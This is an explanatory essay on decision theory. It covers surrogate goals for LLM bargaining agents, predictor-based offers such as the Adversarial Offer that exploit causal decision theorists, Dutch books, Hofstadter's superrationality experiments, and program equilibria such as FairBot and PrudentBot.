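A target can try to make threats harmless when they fail, instead of trying to prevent them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies this idea for AI agents that act on people's behalf. For example, Alice might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could tell his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. This is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what Bob cares about.

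Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed and would cost her the same to carry out, but carrying it out would not harm Bob's business.

Suppose targets refuse 30% of threats in the game with a demand of 40. The target then loses 58 on average, and the threatener gains 25. If the threatener instead threatens to burn 10, and the target's agent reacts in the same way, he still gains 25 on average but she loses only 28. She still loses 40 whenever her agent gives in.

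Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes how people's representatives bargain and leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, however the bargaining would have gone. Bob can therefore adopt a surrogate goal without estimating whether Alice would have made a threat or who would have won, as he would have to if he offered to pay her to leave him alone.

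For this to work, Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about the burned money. Bob has a reason to cheat, because refusing a surrogate threat does him no harm. If his agent refused surrogate threats more often, Alice would do better to threaten him with advertisements again. Even if the agent treats both threats alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by having his agent yield slightly less often to the original threat, but this could hurt him if Alice didn't notice.

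Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios, each with an original threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. They measured whether a model gave in equally often to both. Just explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much worse than two other methods, one of which was training the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had to the originals.

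The other method used three separate prompts. In the first, the model checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model used the second prompt to replace that threat with the corresponding original one. In the third, which did not mention surrogate goals, the model responded to the rewritten scenario. Separating the prompts matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its prompt includes the information that the threat is harmless to its user.

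The two methods matched responses about equally well, but the three prompts had fewer side effects, such as a model trying to stop people from wasting money when nobody was making a threat. The researchers did all their additional training on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The models could only give in or refuse, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a real threatener would trust the arrangement enough to switch to the harmless threat.

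## Offers that exploit prediction

A seller who can predict what a customer will buy can use her predictions to decide which goods to make worthless, just as the blackmailer in the last section used hers to choose her victims.

Such offers grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is almost never wrong sets out two boxes, A and B, and a chooser may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only box B, and nothing otherwise.

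*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the usual argument on each side. People who take only box B will most likely find the large sum, and people who take both will most likely find box B empty. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more than taking only box B. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, and a causal decision theorist takes both. The payoffs are the same as in the twins' dilemma, with the predictor in the twin's place.

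Causal decision theorists end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, but they can reply that they made the best of the boxes they were given. Nobody profits at their expense either, because a causal decision theorist who expects box B to be empty won't pay more to play than the $1,000 in the other box. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist gives his own money to someone else when he could have walked away. Other people would have a reason to set up such a case.

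### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. He has no coin or other source of randomness that she can't predict.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 | Total |
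|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 | $6 |

A causal decision theorist can't change yesterday's prediction, so he uses the same probabilities whichever box he is considering. Call the probabilities of the three predictions p₁, p₂ and p₀. The expected contents of the two boxes add up to

3(p₂ + p₀) + 3(p₁ + p₀) = 3(1 + p₀)

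The buyer expects the two boxes to be worth at least $3 in total, so he must expect at least one to be worth $1.50 or more. That box costs $1, so he buys it, expecting to make at least 50 cents.

The box the causal decision theorist buys contains money only when the seller has wrongly predicted his choice, which happens 25% of the time. The box holds 75 cents on average and he pays $1 for it, so he loses an average of 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist uses this 25% probability when deciding whether to buy, and therefore buys nothing.

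The causal decision theorist knows how accurate the seller's predictions are. After paying for either box, he agrees with her that it is probably empty and wishes he had bought the other one.

The pivotal bribe needed several voters and could also work on evidential decision theorists. This offer needs only one target, and following EDT would be enough to protect him. Like a bidder in the dollar auction, he could have stayed out at no cost, but he buys a box even though his opinion of the seller is accurate.

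Experience doesn't help him either. If she makes the same offer every week and his choices don't affect later offers, he loses about $25 over 100 weeks. His losses confirm that she is right 75% of the time, which he already believed.

A game of rock-paper-scissors can have the same structure. Suppose a stranger will pay you $6 if you win and collect $5 if you lose. You know you win only 30% of such games and lose 40%, so you expect to lose 20 cents per game. But a causal decision theorist still plays, because whatever they believe about the stranger's next move, at least one of the three throws looks worth 33 cents or more.

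FDT also advises against buying a box if the seller's prediction depends on the buyer's reasoning. Its advice is less clear if the seller merely looks up what similar customers have bought. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests that FDT might still favour taking one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with such a predictor. The earlier participants had decision procedures too, so the agent might imagine their choices changing along with her own.

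### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict his answer, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, the buyer forecasts his own future choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays 20 cents to prevent the purchase. He could have kept his money by refusing to pay on both days.

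A Dutch book is a set of deals that together guarantee a loss, even though the person accepts each one willingly. Some philosophers don't count this as a Dutch book if the bookmaker knows more than the customer. To meet this objection, an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside.

If the buyer makes a mistake, he makes it on Tuesday, since someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents. The seller hopes the buyer will refuse to pay, because she expects to make 25 cents if he does.

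### How accurate the seller has to be

A causal decision theorist always buys one of the boxes, so a seller who guesses at random is right half the time. With $3 in the box, she needs to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make a profit. But she can put in less money. He will still buy if the prize is just over $2, because at least one box is then worth just over $1 to him. If her accuracy is q, she makes almost 2q − 1 dollars per sale:

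| Seller's accuracy | Her average profit with a $3 prize | Her average profit with a prize just over $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | −$0.47 | Almost $0.02 |
| 55% | −$0.35 | Almost $0.10 |
| 75% | $0.25 | Almost $0.50 |
| 90% | $0.70 | Almost $0.80 |

The seller only needs to predict the buyer's choice with more than 50% accuracy. People may find it hard to choose unpredictably enough to prevent this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who knows its code can work out exactly what it will do.

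### Tossing a coin

If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, he can let it choose his box. She has probably filled one of the two, so he finds $3 at least half the time and makes 50 cents or more on average.

However, CDT doesn't require him to use the coin. He values a toss at the average of the two boxes' values, so he never prefers it to picking the box he thinks is more valuable. If he values the boxes equally, he may toss the coin, but he may also choose alphabetically, which the seller can predict. She can also break the tie by adding a cent to box 1.

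Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a starker example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. The man can choose a city, and almost certainly die, or toss a coin that Death can't predict. Ahmed thinks he should obviously toss it. But a causal decision theorist who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city gives himself a 50% chance of survival whether he chooses or tosses, so he is indifferent. Solomon finds this indifference plausible, because the coin is as likely to leave the man worse off as better off.

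A seller can also guard against buyers who toss a coin, by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will choose at random. A buyer who tosses a coin then usually loses $1. But he may also refuse to buy, because he no longer knows that at least one box contains money. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that both are empty, he is sure to buy only if the prize is more than $3.33. The seller can offer that much, but her predictions then have to be right more than 70% of the time for her to profit from a buyer who doesn't toss a coin.

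She has an easier method if she can see him toss the coin. She fills the boxes as usual and removes the money if he tosses the coin. The toss would now cause his box to be empty, so CDT gives him a reason to avoid it. He picks a box himself, and she makes the same profit as before.

### Could anyone make this offer?

A defender of CDT could claim that nobody can predict a true causal decision theorist. *When to take one box, when to take two* leaves open whether an argument that some problems of this kind are impossible also applies to the Adversarial Offer. The argument would have to rule out even a seller who is right 51% of the time. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller knows, this would mean that the program can't follow CDT at all, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

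Another defence is that the Adversarial Offer is possible but irrelevant, because CDT was never meant for such cases. But the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Even if CDT didn't apply to such cases, predictable agents like computer programs would still need a decision theory that did.

A defender of CDT could also accept the certain loss in the version with the opt-out. CDT already gives different advice at different times in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor studies him, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit himself to taking one box, but afterwards he would take both. EDT has the same problem if both boxes are transparent. An evidential decision theorist would pay to commit herself to taking one box before she sees the contents, but would take both afterwards.

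In each of these cases, something happens in between that explains the change. The causal decision theorist loses his influence over the prediction, and the evidential decision theorist learns what is in the boxes. The buyer neither learns anything nor loses any influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. The only difference is that Tuesday's choice has become his present one. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes his inconsistency much harder to excuse. In any case, the simple offer involves only one choice.

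### Choices that undermine themselves

Some philosophers add to CDT the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, which means that it still looks best to a causal decision theorist once he knows he will make it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test. In the Adversarial Offer, every option fails. The table gives the buyer's expected profit when the seller is right 75% of the time and her mistakes are evenly divided between the other two predictions:

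| What he expects to do | Value of buying box 1 | Value of buying box 2 | Value of buying neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy neither | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

If the buyer expects to buy neither box, both are probably full, so he wants to buy one. If he has an unpredictable coin, tossing it is ratifiable, meaning that no other option looks better to him once he expects to toss it. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty for people she expects to toss coins, tossing is not ratifiable either.

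In a related approach, which Solomon favours, the agent works out which option looks best, becomes more confident that he will choose it, updates his beliefs about the prediction, and repeats the process until nothing changes. In the Adversarial Offer, this can leave the buyer thinking he is equally likely to take either box. Each box then looks profitable, but he still has to take one. If the seller can foresee which one, the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

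In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks the buyer should choose an option only if it still looks best when he takes into account that he is about to choose it. No option here meets this standard, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can foresee his indecision but not how he will resolve it, the buyer makes a profit on average. The buyer then has no reason to pay the 20 cents, and does better than an evidential decision theorist.

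Even indecision isn't stable if the seller can foresee how the buyer will resolve it. Schwarz says that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, which would make the problem disappear. He also considers the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, a person who knew he was likely to buy a box could reasonably pay the 20 cents, which Schwarz doesn't find very troubling. But the intuition in favor of buying nothing doesn't come from CDT's own calculation, which always values a box more highly. Buying nothing is also what EDT recommends.

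*The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, proposes a different repair. Under this theory, an agent considers the news an act gives about how much it would improve or worsen things, but ignores any news about how good things already were. Unlike orthodox CDT's advice, the theory's advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks he is to choose each act.

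### Choosing a whole plan

If the buyer could commit to a plan before Sunday's prediction, he would commit to buying nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that follows the plan an agent would have chosen before his first decision, whether or not he could have committed to it. A buyer who follows this version doesn't pay to opt out on Monday, because the plan of refusing both offers is 20 cents better.

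Following a plan prevents the certain loss, but the agent still loses money on average. The prediction is made on Sunday, so on Monday a plan to buy a box still looks better to a causal decision theorist than a plan to buy nothing. In the simple offer, which has only one decision, following a plan makes no difference.

It is also unclear when a plan should start. Suppose a man decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday he would plan to take one box, because the plan would influence the scan. Without the peppermint decision, he would first decide on Saturday and take both boxes, so being offered the peppermint would be worth almost $1,000,000 to him.

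It is also unclear whose plan counts. If the buyer's wife follows ordinary CDT and answers Monday's offer using money from their joint account, she will pay the 20 cents to keep her husband from buying a box.

### Refusing to settle on one probability

The buyer could instead admit that he doesn't know how likely each prediction is. Suppose he thinks each box has somewhere between a 20% and an 80% chance of containing money, and he judges each purchase by the lowest chance in that range. Each box is then worth only 60 cents to him, so he buys neither.

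He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both gets him $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore count this among the more promising repairs. But his caution can also cost him money. If an honest shopkeeper had put $3 in one of two boxes at random, and the buyer was just as unsure which box held it, he would turn down a purchase that would earn him 50 cents on average.

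### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells described a similar case in 2019, in which the agent can choose a safe prize. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes together contain $100. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has tried to make sure that the agent's box is empty:

| Frustrater's prediction | Box A | Box B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes box A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| She takes box B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
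| She takes the envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

The two boxes contain $100 in total, so a causal decision theorist values at least one of them at $50 or more. She takes that box instead of the envelope and usually gets nothing.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds a choice between two rooms. The agent gets $35 in the first and faces the Frustrater in the second. A causal decision theorist knows that in the second room she would take a box and probably find it empty, so she enters the first, even though she could have taken an envelope containing $40 in the second.

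Spencer thinks a rational person would always prefer a choice that includes a guaranteed $40 to one where every option pays $35. He faults the causal decision theorist for needing protection from her own future choices. He doesn't fault her for avoiding the second room, since she is right about what she would do there.

Solomon replies that people may prefer the envelope because they dislike risk. A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows for this by giving less weight to the chance of a better outcome. Solomon uses the square of that chance, so a 50% chance counts as 25%. Suppose the agent thinks the Frustrater is 50% likely to have predicted the envelope and 25% likely to have predicted each box. Either box then offers her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100, and its value is

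50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

This is less than $40, so she takes the envelope. If she expects to take it, she also has no reason to avoid the second room.

The result depends on what she believes. If she is 90% sure that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, and splits the remaining 10% evenly between the two boxes, each box is worth about $45 to her, so she takes one. If she keeps deliberating as Solomon recommends and thinks the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, she ends up indifferent between all three options but about 85% confident that she will take the envelope.

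Solomon doesn't insist that such risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, he thinks defenders of CDT can dismiss the envelope's appeal as a familiar mistake. But he admits that they would then need another answer to the case with two rooms.

Under the same weighting, a buyer in the Adversarial Offer who gives each box a 50% chance of containing $3 values each at 75 cents, so he refuses to pay $1. But he always gives at least one box a 50% chance or better of containing money, so he will buy if the seller raises the prize above $4. She makes a profit if she is right more than 75% of the time. Risk aversion therefore makes this buyer harder to exploit, but it doesn't protect him from a seller who predicts accurately enough.

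### Ahmed's insurance

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces causal decision theorists' vulnerability to exploitation to the idea that people have a special view of their own choices. While a causal decision theorist is choosing, he ignores what his act would reveal about things it doesn't cause. Once he has acted, he uses that evidence like anyone else. Someone who offers him a series of choices can exploit this difference.

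Spencer gives an example based on one of Ahmed's. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if she expected him to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. If he bets that it was right, he wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. If he bets that it was wrong, he wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it wasn't.

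| His choices | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bets on a right prediction | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bets on a wrong prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets on a right prediction | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bets on a wrong prediction | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Whatever the causal decision theorist takes, he will then bet that the prediction was right, because that bet is worth $15 on average. He knows this when he chooses what to take. If he thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold the $50 or the debt, he values taking it alone at −$25 and taking both boxes at −$15. He therefore takes both and loses $15 for certain, although he could have guaranteed a gain of $25.

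Spencer sees nothing irrational in this. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that this comparison doesn't excuse the causal decision theorist who avoids the second room, because both her selves, by their own causal estimates, value everything in that room at more than $35.

Ahmed used the original version of the case to attack the main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. He argued that the same should hold for a series of acts, and CDT breaks that rule. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that you control only what you do now and must treat your later choices like someone else's, so it doesn't help that a different combination would have been better.

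Schwarz discusses a case by Gallow in which a causal decision theorist takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects him to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a debt of $100 in the one before it. Suppose he has taken A. If he swaps, she probably predicted it, so A holds the debt and B holds nothing, and he loses $60 instead of $100. If he keeps A, it probably holds nothing and B holds $100, so swapping would have gained him $40 after the fee. Either way, he thinks swapping leaves him $40 better off, so he swaps whichever box he took first. Evidential decision theorists keep their first box and break even.

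Gallow blames a conflict between the agent's selves at different times, as Spencer does in the insurance case. Schwarz doubts that such a conflict can arise when both selves want the same total payoff. He instead compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in the first box only for people who will swap.

### A bet against one's own estimate

Abram Demski has described a more general Dutch book. It requires only that a person might perform some act whose causal expected value differs from its expected value given that the person performs it.

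Suppose a buyer in the Adversarial Offer thinks he is equally likely to choose either box, and that each has a 50% chance of containing money. Before he chooses, a bookmaker sells him a certificate for 20 cents. If he buys box 1, the certificate pays him $1.50 if the box is empty and costs him $1.50 if the box is full. If he doesn't buy box 1, the certificate is void.

The buyer knows that if he buys box 1, it will be empty 75% of the time, so the certificate will be worth 75 cents on average. He is 50% likely to buy that box, so the certificate is worth about 37 cents to him now, and he gladly pays 20 cents for it.

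While the causal decision theorist is choosing a box, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 10 cents. The theorist now uses causal probabilities, which make box 1 equally likely to be full or empty even if he buys that box. The certificate looks worthless to him whatever he does, so he sells it. He has lost 10 cents on the two deals, and the bookmaker did not need to know which box he would choose.

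The argument assumes that the buyer thinks he might choose box 1. If he is certain he won't, he will pay nothing for the certificate, and if he thinks it very unlikely, he will pay very little. The argument also assumes that the bets don't change how likely he is to choose each box, which is easiest to believe if they are small. Finally, he must make the second deal as part of the same choice, so that he values the certificate causally.

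Critics have questioned where his uncertainty comes from. Suppose he firmly intends to buy box 2, but there is a small chance his hand will slip and he will take box 1. The certificate insures him against the slip, so he has a reason to keep it even while he is choosing. Demski answers that CDT should give good advice to everyone, including people who don't reliably follow it.

Demski thinks a decision theory can still use causal reasoning, as long as its estimate of what an act would cause matches what the agent expects on learning that he has performed it. Orthodox CDT breaks this rule in the Adversarial Offer, where it estimates that buying a box would gain at least 50 cents, although a buyer who learned he had bought one would expect to lose 25 cents. Demski doesn't conclude from this that everybody should adopt EDT.

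### Do other theories escape?

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) argues that a case where CDT does worse than EDT proves little, because for almost any two theories, each does better on average in some cases. He describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse than causal ones. Critics who accuse CDT and EDT of inconsistency over time make certain assumptions about what the agent knows. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) finds that, under those assumptions, every theory that satisfies two attractive conditions has similar trouble.

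Philosophers have used the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to construct Dutch books against both causal and evidential decision theorists. In the puzzle, experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the chance of heads is a half or a third. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book against causal decision theorists who answer a third, and combines it with an older one against those who answer a half. Other philosophers have constructed Dutch books against evidential decision theorists who answer a third, and Conitzer also wrote a paper on how to exploit evidential decision theorists in this puzzle.

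These results weaken any argument against CDT that relies on a series of choices, including the 20-cent opt-out. They don't help the buyer on Tuesday, who has only one choice and can keep his dollar by doing nothing.

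## When correlated decisions defeat the manipulation

Following EDT is enough to protect a lone buyer from the Adversarial Offer. In Dal Bó's bribery example, EDT protects the three neighbours only if each treats her own vote as evidence of how the other two will vote. How strong that evidence must be depends on how much the developer pays.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, offering them real money in a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend chose once, and that choice counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. When two cooperators were paired, each earned $3, and when two defectors were paired, each earned $1. A defector paired with a cooperator got $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would make $57 if everybody cooperated and $19 if everybody defected.

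Hofstadter hoped they would all cooperate. He argued that people who face the same problem and rely on reasoning alone must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If so, they will either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, so cooperating is better. He called people superrational if they reason this way and expect each other to do the same.

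Fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, decided that he couldn't affect what anybody else did, so he treated it as fixed. Another, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would then earn him roughly three times as much as cooperating. Buresh used his own inclinations as evidence about other people but held his estimate fixed when he compared his options, as a causal decision theorist can also do.

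### How much correlation the neighbours need

Superrational players are certain that their choices will match, but the neighbours can resist the developer with far less correlation. Dal Bó's model doesn't include correlated votes, so the following calculation adds them to his example.

Let q be the chance that both other neighbours vote the same way as a given neighbour because all three reason alike. Otherwise, their votes are independent of hers. The sale would cost her h, and the developer pays her a token amount e for a yes vote, plus h if that vote is pivotal.

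If all three votes match, a yes vote means that the sale goes through, so she gains e and loses h. A no vote means that the sale fails and she loses nothing. The promise to compensate pivotal voters doesn't help her here, because nobody is pivotal when everyone votes yes. If the votes are independent, voting yes is better by e whatever the others do. Her overall gain from voting yes is therefore

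q(e − h) + (1 − q)e = e − qh

With h at $100 and e at one cent, this is negative if q is above 1 in 10,000. Three evidential decision theorists whose votes are even slightly correlated would reject the sale.

The developer can still win by raising the token payment above qh for every neighbour:

| Chance that all three votes match (q) | Payment each neighbour needs | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|
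| 0.01% | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| 1% | $1 | $3 |
| 10% | $10 | $30 |
| 50% | $50 | $150 |
| 66.7% | $66.67 | $200 |

If q is above two-thirds, it is cheaper to buy two votes outright for slightly more than $100 each. Correlation can't prevent this, because a neighbour who accepts such an offer comes out slightly ahead even if the sale goes through, and one who refuses can't do better than break even. The neighbours' similarity can therefore raise the price from three cents to at most about $200.

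Only two of the neighbours need to think this way. If the third is a causal decision theorist, she votes yes and keeps her cent, but the sale still fails by two votes to one.

In a larger committee, the votes don't all have to match. A member should compare the probability that the others pass the sale without her if she votes yes with the probability if she votes no. The difference takes the place of q. If it is one percentage point for each of the 52 members the developer approaches in a committee of 101, the developer has to pay them about $52 in total instead of 52 cents. That is still far less than the $5,100 it would cost to buy 51 votes outright.

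The developer could also try to make the neighbours' decisions less alike. Hofstadter wrote his letter so that all his friends would see the problem the same way. The developer could do the opposite by giving each neighbour a different offer and a different reason to accept it.

### Bigger rewards and votes in sequence

The raider's two-tier bid is harder to defeat because he offers investors much more than a cent to sell. If all 100 investors make the same choice, each gets $97.50 a share by selling and $101 by refusing, so selling is $3.50 worse. If their choices are independent, selling is better by at least $3.71. An evidential decision theorist therefore refuses only if the chance that everyone else's choice matches hers is above about 51%. If she expects everyone else to sell whenever their choices are independent of hers, selling is better by $7.50 in that case, and she refuses only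 if the chance of a match is above 68%.

A rule-setter can also remove the correlation by making people choose in sequence. Suppose the developer asks the neighbours to vote aloud, one after another. The last neighbour already knows how the other two voted, so her vote gives her no evidence about theirs, and she votes yes for the extra cent. The second neighbour can predict this and has already heard the first, so she votes yes too. The first can predict both votes and does the same. The developer again pays three cents, even if all three neighbours follow EDT. An FDT agent voting last might still vote no, because the earlier voters may have based their predictions on the same reasoning she is using.

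### The causalist's answer

A causal decision theorist can accept all these figures and still vote yes in a simultaneous vote, because her vote is evidence of how her neighbours vote but doesn't influence them. She thinks the neighbours need a contract. An agreement that fined each of them two cents for voting yes would make voting no the dominant choice under the original offer.

Hofstadter would cooperate even if the other players' answers were already sealed in envelopes. He compares this to correcting an arithmetic mistake. A girl who divides 507 by 13 and gets 49, then corrects her answer to 39, also changes her mind about what other people have written, but she doesn't think their answers have changed. A causal decision theorist agrees with this description, but doesn't see why a more pleasant belief about the envelopes is a reason to cooperate.

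A causal decision theorist can also accept that all rational players will choose alike. If CDT is right, they will all defect and get $19 each. To conclude that they should cooperate, Hofstadter needs the further assumption that a rational player compares only the outcomes in which everybody makes the same choice. A causal decision theorist rejects that assumption.

### How alike are real people?

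It is hard to tell whether people's choices are correlated by even 1 in 10,000. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random had a 56% chance of having made the same choice, but two people who each defected independently with a probability of 70% would match 58% of the time. Once the general tendency is known, people can often make the same choice even if one person's choice is no evidence about another's.

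His friends also had very different reasons for cooperating. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Dorothy Denning defected while her husband Peter cooperated, the reverse of what Hofstadter had predicted.

Hofstadter then offered *Scientific American* readers a "Luring Lottery" with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries by writing that number on a postcard. He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Their best common plan was for each to roll a 6,667-sided die and enter once if a particular side came up, which would have made the average prize almost $520,000.

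More than 2,000 people replied. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, but 33 asked for a million and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number with more digits than anyone could write down. The prize was worth practically nothing. Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who asked for more than a million entries expected to be the only one doing so and didn't consider that others would have the same idea. He had expected something like this, which was one reason he was sure the magazine wasn't risking its million dollars.

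Taking similarity into account can also make a group do worse. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if there is at least a 10% chance that all nineteen others will hold back.

Suppose one player notices that she is slightly tempted to push, and concludes that each of the others has a 12% chance of pushing. The chance that all nineteen hold back is then only about 9%, so she pushes. Her small doubt grows because she takes it as evidence that the others share it. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt".

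### A puzzle about duplicates

Even perfect correlation doesn't always make CDT's advice clear. Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, considers two players who are perfect duplicates in identical surroundings, in a world where the past fully determines what happens next. Both know this. Each must choose option 1 or option 2:

| | Duplicate chooses 1 | Duplicate chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
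| **She chooses 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **She chooses 2** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent and her duplicate are certain to make the same choice, so each will get 1 if they choose option 2 and nothing if they choose option 1. An evidential decision theorist chooses option 2. But if a causal decision theorist is sure that she will choose option 2, she is also sure that her duplicate will, and option 1 then looks better. If she instead becomes sure that she will choose option 1, option 2 looks better.

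The two options look equally good to her if she thinks her duplicate is two-thirds likely to choose option 2. She then calculates that each is worth about 1.33, although she knows she can't get more than 1. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the duplicates' coins will land the same way.

In the twins' dilemma, a causal decision theorist could say that defecting was better whatever the twin did, but she can't say that about either option here. Schwarz wanted CDT to recommend option 2, but wasn't sure how it could. He asked whether it is legitimate to choose an option because it has a good chance of leading to a particular result when you are certain that this result will never occur. He felt more confident about choosing option 2 than about taking one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

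### Programs that read each other

Correlation can also persuade causal decision theorists to cooperate if one player's choice of decision procedure affects what the other does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit computer programs to choose for them. Each program can read the other's text. In the token trade, Red and Green could both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, give the token. Otherwise, keep it.*

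Both programs then give, and each player gets $200. If Green submits any other program, Red's program keeps her token, so Green gets at most $100. The two programs form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by replacing only their own. Green's choice of program causes Red's program to give or keep, so he can cooperate while still following CDT.

The neighbours could use the same method against the developer. Each could submit a program that votes no if all three programs are identical, and yes otherwise. A neighbour who submitted a different program to earn the extra cent would cause the other two to vote yes, and would lose almost $100.

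However, the scheme is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a copy-matching program will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment. If one neighbour's program contained an extra comment, all three programs would vote yes and the developer would get the land for three cents.

Program equilibria can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that they can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their acts or randomising independently, as long as no player gets less than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the token trade, Green's program could always give while Red's gave only half the time, so Red would average $250 and Green $100. Green would have no reason to change his program if Red's kept her token against any other program.

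Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for programs that could cooperate without being identical. Two programs that each simulate the other could keep doing so forever, so the researchers designed FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than both failing to find a proof and defecting. Roughly, if a mathematical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so a proof that both cooperate would make them cooperate. The system can prove this fact about them, so it can also prove that they cooperate.

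FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them by defecting. But a FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though the FairBot could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

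In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer return to programs that run their opponents' code. These programs treat two opponents the same way if the opponents behave the same way, so an extra comment in an opponent's code doesn't matter.

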